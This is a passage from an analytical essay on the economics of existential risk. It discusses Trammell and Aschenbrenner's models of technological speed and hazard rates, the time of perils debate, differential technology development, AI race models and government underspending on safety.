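| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | Anything below 100% |
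| 0.01% | 8.6% | 59% | 99.99% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.09% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging AI only by humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years can lead to strange choices. If the extinction risk after the AI transition were 0.05% a year, launching AI with a 99% chance of immediate extinction would raise the chance of surviving 10,000 years from about 0.005% to 0.007%, but cut humanity's average survival time from 1,000 years to 20. Average survival time is a more sensible measure, and by it the acceptable AI risk depends only on how far AI would lower the hazard rate. The highest acceptable risk would be 50% if AI halved the hazard rate and 10% if AI lowered it by a tenth.

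Even when a very dangerous AI is better than no AI, a later and safer one may be much better. Suppose building AI now carries a 50% existential risk, and this risk falls by 10% a year. Suppose also that background risk is 0.1% a year, and that safe AI would eliminate it. Waiting 39 years, until the AI risk had fallen to about 1%, would raise humanity's chance of long-term survival from 50% to 95%.

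The case for accepting almost any AI risk also assumes that humanity could never become safe without AI. Suppose background risk started at 0.1% a year, and vaccines, arms control and other measures reduced it by 1% each year. The annual risks would add up to 0.1 over all future time, giving humanity a 90.5% chance of surviving indefinitely without AI. Even an AI that immediately eliminated all other risks would then lower total risk only if its own risk were below 9.5%.

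## Faster progress when danger depends on the level of technology

Faster economic growth brings every technology forward, including both new pathogens and new vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider state risk, which adds up for as long as humanity remains at a dangerous level of technology. They conclude that even if technology is the source of most existential risk, a lasting speed-up of all technology either lowers the probability that a catastrophe ever happens or leaves it unchanged, provided the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology.

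### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

Suppose the hazard rate h(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level combines dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, with protective ones, such as detecting new diseases early. The hazard rate can rise or fall as A increases, but it never reaches zero. Technology advances without limit.

Since technology passes through each level exactly once, we can add up cumulative risk level by level instead of year by year. If s(A) is the speed of progress at level A, a small step dA takes dA/s(A) years, so

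cumulative risk = ∫ h(t) dt = ∫ [h(A)/s(A)] dA.

Speed appears only in the denominator. If crossing some range of technology takes ten years at a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, it adds 0.02 to cumulative risk. Crossing it in five years at the same rate adds 0.01.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology has three stages left before the world becomes almost perfectly safe. Each takes 50 years at the usual speed, and the hazard rates are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year. The probability of catastrophe is then:

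| Course | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 4.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| First stage takes 25 years | 9.5% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| Every stage takes 25 years | 9.5% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Second stage starts 5 years early, third on the usual date | 5.8% | 18.9% | 22.9% |
| Technology stops at the first stage | 4.9% | 9.5% | 100% |

Hurrying through the first stage almost doubles the risk over 50 years, because people reach the most dangerous stage sooner. But they also leave it sooner, so the total risk falls by two percentage points. The benefit appears only after year 125, when the faster world has become safe while the slower one is still dangerous. People living through the first century would see the hazard rate rise earlier than expected and might reasonably conclude that faster progress had been a mistake.

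In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this reverses a common view. Concern for the near future can be a reason to slow technology down, but in this model concern for humanity's long-term survival cannot.

The fourth course in the table is a brief rise in the level of technology. People get dangerous tools five years early, but later progress slows, so the safer stage arrives no sooner than before. Total risk rises because they spend five extra years at the higher hazard rate. If the next stage were safer than the current one, reaching it early would lower the risk. This case matters for AI because a burst of discoveries might be followed by a slowdown that returns technology to its old path, whereas a lasting acceleration would also bring forward all the later stages, including the safe ones.

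### When cumulative risk is infinite

A temporary acceleration lowers total risk only if cumulative risk is finite. If the hazard rate levels off above zero, skipping ten years of danger does not help, because the remaining cumulative risk is still infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that someone who cares only about whether a catastrophe ever happens has nothing to lose from a temporary acceleration.

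A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can make cumulative future risk finite when it would otherwise be infinite. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows by 2% a year, compounding, cumulative future risk is 0.05 and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows each year by 2% of today's level, without compounding, the hazard rate falls too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. A catastrophe is then eventually certain, although humanity would still have a 61% chance of surviving a million years.

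### Stopping for ever and stopping for a while

If technology stops advancing forever, the hazard rate stays constant, and any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If this cycle repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

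In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer without adding to cumulative risk, so society does not have to choose between consumption and survival. If state risk is the only danger, faster growth is always safer. Danger from the process of developing technology can limit the safest rate, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary.

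2PM takes this as an argument against pauses, on the grounds that pausing cannot reduce a danger that already exists. The model supports a weaker claim. A ten-year pause during the first stage in the table would add 0.01 to cumulative risk and raise the total from 22.1% to 22.9%. The model also rules out the main benefit that supporters of a pause expect, because its hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and ten years of preparation would not lower it.

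The case against permanent stagnation also depends on a long horizon. In the example, stopping at the first stage is safer than continuing if the horizon is anywhere between 50 and 250 years. Someone who cares mainly about their grandchildren might therefore prefer to stop.

### Why richer societies might choose more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, speeding it up to reduce risk relies on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their second model gives a reason to expect a reversal even if each new technology, by itself, makes the world more dangerous.

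In this model, A is also the most that society could consume. It actually consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety. The sacrifice might be money spent on detecting pandemics, or a ban on a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

h = h₀ × A^α × x^m,

where h₀ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and m measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. In their simulation, α = 1 and m = 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard rate if society continues to consume everything it can. Consuming only half of what it could cuts the hazard rate to a quarter.

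They assume that m is above 1, so safety has diminishing returns. With m = 2, giving up the first 10% of consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up the next 10% removes another 17%.

They also assume that m is greater than α, which means society can always use new technology to become safer without becoming poorer. If technology doubles, society could keep its old level of consumption, which would now be half of what it could consume. With α = 1 and m = 2, this would multiply the hazard rate by 2 × 1/4, halving it. If m were less than α, the hazard rate would rise even if society put all its new wealth into safety. The only way to become safe would be to let consumption shrink towards zero, which they count as another way of destroying civilization.

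A planner chooses x to maximize discounted welfare, with no special concern for the distant future. While society is poor, extra consumption is very valuable and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose. The planner eventually starts giving up some consumption for safety, and these sacrifices grow fast enough to bring the hazard rate down.

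Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution, which rises as poor countries industrialize and falls once they can afford to clean up. The effect arises because extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a study of how AI companies should divide their computing power, assumes that each unit of AI services has the same value at every date. It notes that growth would raise the value of safety relative to consumption if a richer society valued extra consumption less.

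### Why survival requires η above 1

Whether the hazard rate falls quickly enough depends on relative risk aversion (η). Suppose the planner considers letting society consume 1% more. Utility rises by 1% of C^(1−η), where C is consumption. The hazard rate rises by m%, which costs m% of h × V, where V is the value of the future. On the best path these are equal, so once society has begun making sacrifices,

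h = C^(1−η) / (m × V).

If η is above 1, utility and V both have upper limits, while the numerator keeps falling as people get richer. With η = 2, for example, each doubling of consumption eventually halves the hazard rate. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving forever.

Catastrophe is certain if η is 1 or less. If η = 1, the numerator stays at 1 while V grows roughly in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls like 1/t, too slowly for its sum over time to be finite. If η is below 1, the numerator and V grow at the same rate, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. However rich people in such a society become, they still accept some further danger for more consumption.

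The evidence does not clearly show whether η is above or below this threshold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, but Elminejad and colleagues found a corrected mean of 1 for economics. If η is exactly 1 and the other inputs to the simulation are right, the chance of survival eventually falls about tenfold each time the period becomes ten times longer.

Below the threshold, faster progress can shorten humanity's expected future. With η = 0.5 and the same other inputs, the hazard rate settles at 0.5% a year, which gives an average survival time of 200 years. Stopping technological progress at a level where the hazard rate is 0.1% a year would give an average of 1,000 years. The chance of surviving forever is zero in both cases, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main measure treats them as equally bad despite the fivefold difference in average survival time.

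Above the threshold, safety policy strengthens the case for acceleration in two ways. Faster growth means society is rich enough to make large sacrifices for safety sooner. It also affects policy before anyone is richer, because the planner has more to protect when the future looks better. A permanent increase in the level of technology has much the same effect on policy as a proportional cut in the discount rate (ρ). So people who want society to care more about the distant future could get a similar result by making society richer.

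Policy also changes how a brief rise in technology affects risk. Before society starts making sacrifices, the rise increases risk, as it did without policy. After that, it lowers risk, because the planner responds to the extra wealth by cutting x enough to more than offset the extra danger.

Technology also has to grow quickly for a society to become safe enough to survive forever. If it grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be above five, given the simulation's inputs. If it improved by the same amount every year, even the best possible policy would not make the society safe enough.

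### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with η = 1.5 and with both the discount rate and the growth rate of technology at 2% a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the 75th year represents the present. They chose the remaining inputs so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, a figure they take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and peaks about 25 years from now, so neither value is a finding.

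From today onwards, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Their equations also give the path in more detail:

| Years from now | Consumption given up for safety | Hazard rate per year | Catastrophe so far | Catastrophe so far if technology stops today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.11% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 0.18% | 3% | 3% |
| 75 | 46% | 0.14% | 11% | 8% |
| 125 | 71% | 0.11% | 16% | 13% |
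| 225 | 92% | 0.07% | 23% | 22% |
| 325 | 97% | 0.04% | 27% | 30% |
| For ever | | | 35% | 100% |

The hazard rate takes a century to fall from its peak back to its present level, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. Stopping technological progress today would be safer for about the first 275 years. In this simulation, therefore, growth benefits almost only people who will live several centuries from now.

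The sacrifices are also enormous. In 125 years, society gives up 71% of what it could consume, but people are still about three and a half times as rich as today because potential consumption has grown twelvefold. No society has restrained itself on a similar scale to prevent extinction. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real sacrifice, because it omits the cost of regulations and measures adopted partly for other reasons. They note that 300 years ago people had hardly any concept of a human-made existential catastrophe, so the share of consumption given up for safety has only increased.

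In the simulation, society spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks, which does not match the present. The paper attributes this to the form of the hazard function. If the first small amounts of spending were extremely effective, society would start spending while the hazard rate was still rising, and the long-run decline in the hazard rate would be the same.

In the paper's example, technology jumps today to the level it would otherwise reach in ten years, an increase of 22%. Humanity skips ten years with an average annual hazard rate of about 0.11%, so cumulative risk falls by 0.011. The chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65% to just under 66%.

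This gain is small for such a large event, and a safety measure that permanently cut the hazard rate by 2.6% at every level of technology would achieve the same gain. The leap would also raise the risk over the next 25 years from 3.4% to about 4%, because people would reach the peak ten years sooner. Near the peak, the same leap would be worth about 1.2 points because the hazard rate is higher there.

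### The time of perils

These results assume that the current danger is temporary. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have defended versions of it. In the version Harris describes, the dangerous period lasts less than 50 centuries and the risk afterwards is below 1% a century. Anyone who thinks that existential risk is high now and that humanity may still have a very long future has to accept something like this hypothesis.

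Thorstad objects that supporters have mostly asserted the hypothesis without giving much reason to believe it. One of their arguments is that human wisdom will catch up with human power. He replies that neither better coordination nor more patient governments seem likely to reduce the risk enough. Another argument is that people will settle other planets, but this would offer little protection against misaligned AI or bioterrorism. According to Harris, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but still finds it unconvincing.

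Thorstad's criticisms concern Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which consumption drives existential risk. In practice, the worst dangers probably come from technology. The risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, however much they consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism, and on this point they seem right, because in the newer model technology itself raises the hazard rate and the rate can still fall.

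Thorstad also doubted that more work on safety would be enough to control the risks. He argued, for example, that further reducing the risk from asteroids would require technology for deflecting them, which people would probably also use for mining and war, and so might increase the danger. The newer model does not resolve this doubt, because it assumes that m is greater than α, which means society can always buy enough safety with its new wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption by pointing out that if it is false, humanity is doomed at any speed of growth. That may be a good reason to act as if the assumption were true, but it is not evidence for it.

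Another objection is that real governments may not behave like an ideal planner. The planner in the newer model can be quite impatient, which makes the assumption less demanding than it first appears, but the model still has only one planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Wealth might then do little to make them more cautious. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result.

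If all of its assumptions hold, the model produces a time of perils. With the simulation's inputs, the hazard rate falls below 1% per century after about 700 years, well within 50 centuries. By then technology would have to be about a million times as productive as it is now, and society would be giving up more than 99.9% of what it could consume, though people would still be roughly 300 times as rich as today. It is hard to have much confidence that 2% growth will continue for that long. The model shows that ordinary preferences could produce a temporary peak in risk, so the hypothesis is less arbitrary than Thorstad suggested. But the model is much weaker evidence that the peak will happen, or that it will come soon.

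Another common reason for believing in the time of perils is that safe AI might end it. Thorstad leaves this argument out of his paper because it raises too many separate questions. One reader of Harris's summary complained that he had set aside the strongest case for the hypothesis. Another replied that the idea of an aligned AI fixing everything for ever is popular in a few subcultures but far from proven.

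In the same discussion, Wei Dai gave a reason that doesn't depend on wealth or on any particular view of AI. Once a civilization has discovered nearly everything useful, new inventions will no longer surprise it, and it can build defences against every known danger. Risk could then stay high only if some threat had no defence or had one too expensive to build, and he put the chance of such a threat at perhaps 20%. But this argument requires technology to stop advancing eventually, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model rules out. If even a small hazard remained at that final level, catastrophe would be certain in the end, as it is for a society that stagnates.

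## When the speed or direction of progress adds risk

If danger depends only on the level of technology, speeding everything up never makes an eventual catastrophe more likely. This result can fail if rapid progress is dangerous in itself, if AI advances faster than the technology and institutions that protect people from it, or if governments respond to danger much less sensibly than the planner in the model.

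### Experiments run together or one after another

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a hazard rate that depends on the speed of progress (s) as well as the level of technology (A):

h = h₀ × A^α × s^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed, s, raises the risk per unit time. At ζ = 0, that risk depends only on the level of technology. Crossing a small range of technology takes time proportional to 1/s, so the cumulative risk of crossing it is proportional to s^ζ/s, or s^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

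Suppose humanity has ten dangerous experiments ahead of it, and running one a year creates a hazard rate of 1% a year. Running two a year gets through them in five years instead of ten:

| ζ | Hazard rate at two a year | Total risk at one a year | Total risk at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

At ζ = 1, each experiment is equally dangerous whether or not another is under way. ζ could be below 1 if experiments protected against one another, as when one laboratory studies a virus while another develops a vaccine, and above 1 if running more experiments left inspectors less time for each, or if two accidents at once would overwhelm the hospitals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ.

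Jones compared technological development to Russian roulette in *Life and Growth* (2016). A player's risk depends on how many times he pulls the trigger, not on how quickly, so ζ = 1. In the version of the formula that matches this model, α = −1, and every doubling of technology carries the same risk however long it takes. Jones's later model of AI works the same way. In the example, society runs an AI for 40 years at a total extinction risk of one in three. An AI that was twice as fast and twice as dangerous per year would bring the same consumption in 20 years at the same total risk.

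Gan similarly assumes that the danger of training stronger AI models depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. On this assumption, slowing down reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to make the models safer.

When all the risk comes from new technology, the safest course is to stop completely, because the remaining experiments never happen. But slowing down without stopping can be worse than hurrying. With ζ = 0.5, running one experiment every ten years would raise the total risk from 9.5% to 27%. The slow programme would look safer for a long time, since its risk over the first decade would be only 3%, but it would reduce the total risk only if people abandoned it early.

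### How policy changes the threshold

A planner who can trade consumption for safety will respond to faster progress. As in the model of state risk, let x be the fraction of potential consumption that society actually consumes, and multiply the hazard rate by x^m. Once society has started making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if

ζ < 1 + m/(η − 1).

With the inputs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation (m = 2 and η = 1.5), the limit is 5 instead of 1. Suppose ζ = 2 and progress doubles in speed. The hazard rate would quadruple if the planner did not respond. But the planner cuts consumption by 43% while the acceleration lasts, so the hazard rate rises by only 32%. Society crosses this range of technology in half the time, so the cumulative risk of crossing it falls by 34%.

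A higher η makes the condition harder to meet, because cutting consumption becomes painful more quickly and the planner cuts less. At η = 4 the limit is about 1.7. The planner then cuts consumption by 24% in response to the same doubling of speed, and cumulative risk rises by 15%.

The looser limit depends on one sacrifice protecting against everything happening at the time. Suppose two experiments each need a safety measure that halves consumption while it lasts. Society has to halve its consumption for two periods if the experiments run in sequence, but for only one if they run together and can share the measure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every biological experiment under way. In contrast, each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety probably includes both kinds of work. A published method for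 detecting deception could help every developer, but each new model still needs its own tests.

The looser limit also applies only after sacrifices have begun. Until then the limit is still 1, and in the simulation sacrifices don't begin for another 25 years. Real societies already spend something on safety, so it is unclear which limit describes the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their treatment of transition risk is far from thorough, and that in other plausible models policy would probably not make acceleration safer.

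### The growth rate that minimizes risk

In practice people face both state risk and transition risk, and the December 2025 version of the paper combines them. According to a passage quoted by 2PM, if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1), each increase in speed adds more danger than the last, so faster growth raises transition risk while it lowers state risk. The safest rate of growth is then where the two effects balance.

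Suppose, with invented numbers, that state risk is 0.1% a year at any speed. Transition risk is 0.05% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of the speed. A range of technology that takes 50 years to cross today then carries the following risk:

| Speed compared with today | Years taken | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
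| 0.1 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 39.5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 7.2% |
| 1.4 | 35 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 22.5% |

The safest speed is about 1.4 times today's. It can never be zero while there is any state risk, because as progress slows to a halt, the time spent at each level grows without limit, and so does the cumulative state risk. If ζ were 1 or less, there would be no safest speed, since going faster would always lower total risk.

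The safest rate of progress can be positive but much slower than today's. With ζ = 2, the safest speed, as a multiple of today's, is the square root of state risk divided by transition risk at today's speed. If state risk were 0.1% a year and transition risk were 0.4% instead of 0.05%, the safest speed would be half of today's. If state risk were only 0.001% a year and transition risk stayed at 0.05%, it would be about a seventh. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the safest rate may easily be high, but that depends on the sizes of the two risks, which nobody knows precisely.

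The table also shows that moderate changes in speed have little effect on risk near the risk-minimizing speed, whereas a tenfold acceleration roughly triples the risk. Forethought's scenario of a century of progress in a decade would be an acceleration of that size. If ζ is above 1 for the technologies involved, past experience with 2% growth offers little reassurance about such an acceleration.

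Planners also have to choose a speed before they know how dangerous a technology is. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026), cited by Gan, found that adjusting the speed limit as new information arrives gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the dangers.

### When AI moves ahead of protection

So far, faster progress has brought protective technology forward along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. Technology raises the hazard rate, while safety measures lower it on a fixed schedule that faster technology cannot change. Measure time (t) in centuries and start the hazard rate at 10% a century:

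h = 10% × (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)².

The numerator is the level of technology, which grows faster when k is larger, and the denominator is progress in safety. Cumulative risk over all future time is 0.1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more.

| Period | Chance of survival, k = 0.5 | Chance of survival, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 94% | 92% |
| 10 centuries | 87% | 63% |
| 100 centuries | 84% | 16% |
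| For ever | 82% | 0 |

The hazard rate falls in both columns, but with faster technology it falls too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. Even a smaller acceleration, raising k from 0.5 to 0.9, would cut the chance of surviving forever from 82% to 37%. If safety had also sped up, so that everything happened twice as fast, the chance would have risen from 82% to 90%.

Much of what protects people may not speed up along with AI. Legislatures need time to pass laws, governments need time to negotiate treaties, and vaccine trials have to last long enough to show whether people become ill. Philip Trammell is studying how far research depends on experiments that have to follow one another, and how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect catastrophic risk, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Philip Trammell*. If protective technologies need many slow experiments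 and dangerous ones need mostly computation, AI that automates research will speed up the dangerous ones more.

Safety research on AI may be hard to speed up. In Gan's scenario, researchers would have to reduce the hazard from operating the most capable model 57-fold to keep it under a ceiling of about 5% a month. With the usual 5% of computing power, this would take almost four years, but at full speed developers would build that model within 18 months. Using all computing power for safety, 20 times the usual amount, would speed up the research less than threefold, so it would still take more than 17 months. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. If they are even roughly right, extra computing power cannot fully make up for having less time.

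A result about speeding up all technology therefore does not settle whether to speed up AI, though some readers have concluded that it does. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter commentary on the paper, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI risks. It ends by warning that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. The ten-step argument works if each step is equally safe at either speed and the danger of each step builds up with time. But people who disagree about AI usually disagree about those assumptions, because one side expects slower developers to learn more before each step.

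Unlike most technologies, AI might speed up the development of others. If it accelerated vaccines, arms control and safety research as much as it accelerated weapons, its overall effect would be close to sector-neutral. The order in which these uses arrived would then matter a great deal.

### Choosing what to speed up

Suppose that in 25 years AI will let people design a dangerous new pathogen, that a good defence will be ready in 30 years, and that the hazard rate in between is 0.5% a year.

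| What changes | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Risk in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 25 | Year 30 | 2.5% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 12.5 | Year 15 | 1.2% |
| Only the danger comes twice as fast | Year 12.5 | Year 30 | 8.4% |
| Only the defence comes twice as fast | Year 25 | Year 15 | 0 |
| Danger comes five years late | Year 30 | Year 30 | 0 |

Speeding up everything helps here, but developing defences first helps more. Bostrom has long recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the dangers from nature or other technologies, an approach he calls differential technological development.

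Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders, who can influence the relative timing of technologies even when they cannot stop any of them. Some protective technologies make a particular technology safer to use, as better containment does for a virology laboratory. Others, such as vaccines, protect people from harm that someone else causes. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy, provide much the same benefit with less danger. In AI, a system that can only predict protein structures might sometimes substitute for a general-purpose agent.

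Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their argument applies mainly to policies too broad to distinguish vaccine work from pathogen engineering.

Speeding up a defence has a practical advantage over slowing down a danger, because a single government or foundation can pay for a vaccine, while a ban on dangerous research fails if one capable country ignores it. But it can be hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. In Thorstad's example, people might also use asteroid deflection for war. AI safety research might also make AI more capable, and Gan tests a version of his model in which it does.

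Several recent proposals apply the principle within AI. Gan describes one from the AI Futures Project that would reserve minimum shares of a company's computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Capability research would get at most 5%, compared with 50% in Gan's full-speed scenario. Because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, a company with the same hardware and models would advance at about a third of its full speed, while safety research would get five times as much computing power. Gan also considers a milder rule that would change the direction of progress without slowing AI, by moving computing power from customers to safety research and leaving capability research's share unchanged.

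Other proposals concern what people use AI for. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), also from Forethought, recommends speeding up AI applications that would help people understand their situation, coordinate with one another and defend against particular threats. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* likewise favours pushing progress towards beneficial AI while building guardrails against harmful AI. It warns that a global pause would also be risky, because it would make long-term stagnation more likely. The seriousness of this risk depends on how likely a temporary pause is to become permanent, since a short one would add only a few years of exposure to other risks.

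*Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice between acceleration, differential development and a shutdown as a trade-off between risks, and warns against assuming that society will stay the same if technology stops advancing. That seems right, but the size of each risk still has to be worked out case by case.

### Companies that race

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner responds to faster progress by spending more on safety, but competing companies may spend less. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, putting resources into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety work delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe once someone builds it.

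If more firms share the same total industry resources, they shift resources from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and be more dangerous. Competition can therefore make speed dangerous even if the experiments do not affect one another, as when ζ = 1.

In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect to lose by succeeding. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm values being first to a safe AGI at 100 and a catastrophe at −50, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, coming first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. If the chance is 70%, coming first is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. But letting a rival come first is worth −35, because the firm still suffers from any catastrophe and gains nothing if the AGI is safe. Each firm therefore tries to build AGI first, even though all of them would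 be better off if nobody built it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that governments can sometimes make AGI safer by letting companies merge, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments, or setting up a cautious public developer. But the same policy can have opposite effects in different markets. For instance, cutting each firm's resources could make AGI safer or more dangerous, so a regulator would first have to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number.

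Governments can be caught in the same kind of race. Standard investment theory predicts that people will wait before making a large, uncertain investment. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up their investment in AI, even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a model in which each side gains by moving first and failure can do far more harm than losing the money invested.

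Races are more dangerous when developers disagree about the risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous system are those who most underestimate the danger. So even if the average developer judged the risk correctly, the first to deploy might underestimate it.

### Governments that spend too little

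The planner in the growth model only has to weigh safety against consumption at an ordinary discount rate. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments fall well short of even this standard.

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley assume that each disaster would kill at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people. An average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

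Suppose a programme could reduce this 1% by a tenth. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones uses, the programme would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, at its 2018 level, would come to about $80 billion over a decade. Measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and stricter laboratory safety would not have to work very well to justify much higher spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI safety, and calls current efforts vastly insufficient.

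Shulman and Thornley admit that the estimates for AI are especially speculative, but reply that the exact figures often do not matter because many measures would be worthwhile even if the risk were much lower. It is probably harder to estimate how much risk a given programme would remove. Valuing hundreds of millions of lives this way also overstates what a country could pay, as Martin and Pindyck warned. But the gap between the programme's value and current spending is so large that it would remain even after large corrections.

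### How bad policy has to be

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, but reply that a policy failure would reverse their result only if it were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich enough to afford safety sooner. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of failure.

A policy failure can be disastrous without making acceleration harmful. Suppose a government always acts as if the future were worth a tenth of its true value. With the simulation's inputs, it would start making sacrifices about 80 years later than the planner. The hazard rate would peak at almost 0.9% a year instead of 0.18%, and humanity's chance of long-run survival would fall from 65% to about 10%. Yet a sudden ten-year leap in technology would still lower total risk slightly, because this government eventually responds to wealth, and the leap would bring its response forward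 by ten years.

If the government never responded, the hazard rate would keep rising with technology. Catastrophe would be certain at any growth rate above zero, but faster growth would bring it sooner.

The reply is weakest when policy depends on the date rather than on how advanced technology is. Suppose governments do nothing until a fixed date and then behave exactly as the planner would. The planner would begin making sacrifices in 25 years. With the same inputs, a ten-year leap today raises total risk if governments begin more than about 43 years from now. If they wait a century, the leap lowers the chance of long-run survival from about 53% to 50%, because living with more dangerous technology and no extra protection during the wait outweighs the later benefit of reaching the safer stages ten years sooner.

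A delay of less than 20 years beyond the best date does not seem very severe or lasting by the standards of international politics. If AI progress speeds up but governments don't regulate or negotiate any faster, the case for speed depends mostly on the assumption that safety policy keeps up with technology.

This model also poses a difficulty for supporters of acceleration who oppose regulation, because in it faster growth reduces risk largely by hastening the day when society severely restricts dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper does not support the view that society should never make large sacrifices for safety, which they think some opponents of heavy AI regulation hold.

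## What AI does to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war

Cowen's claim that AI lowers total risk holds only if AI reduces dangers that people already face, and the usual examples are pandemics and nuclear war. AI has probably already raised the risk of engineered pandemics somewhat, while most of the protection it could bring is still to come. It could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, and many of the protective uses depend on agreement between rival governments.

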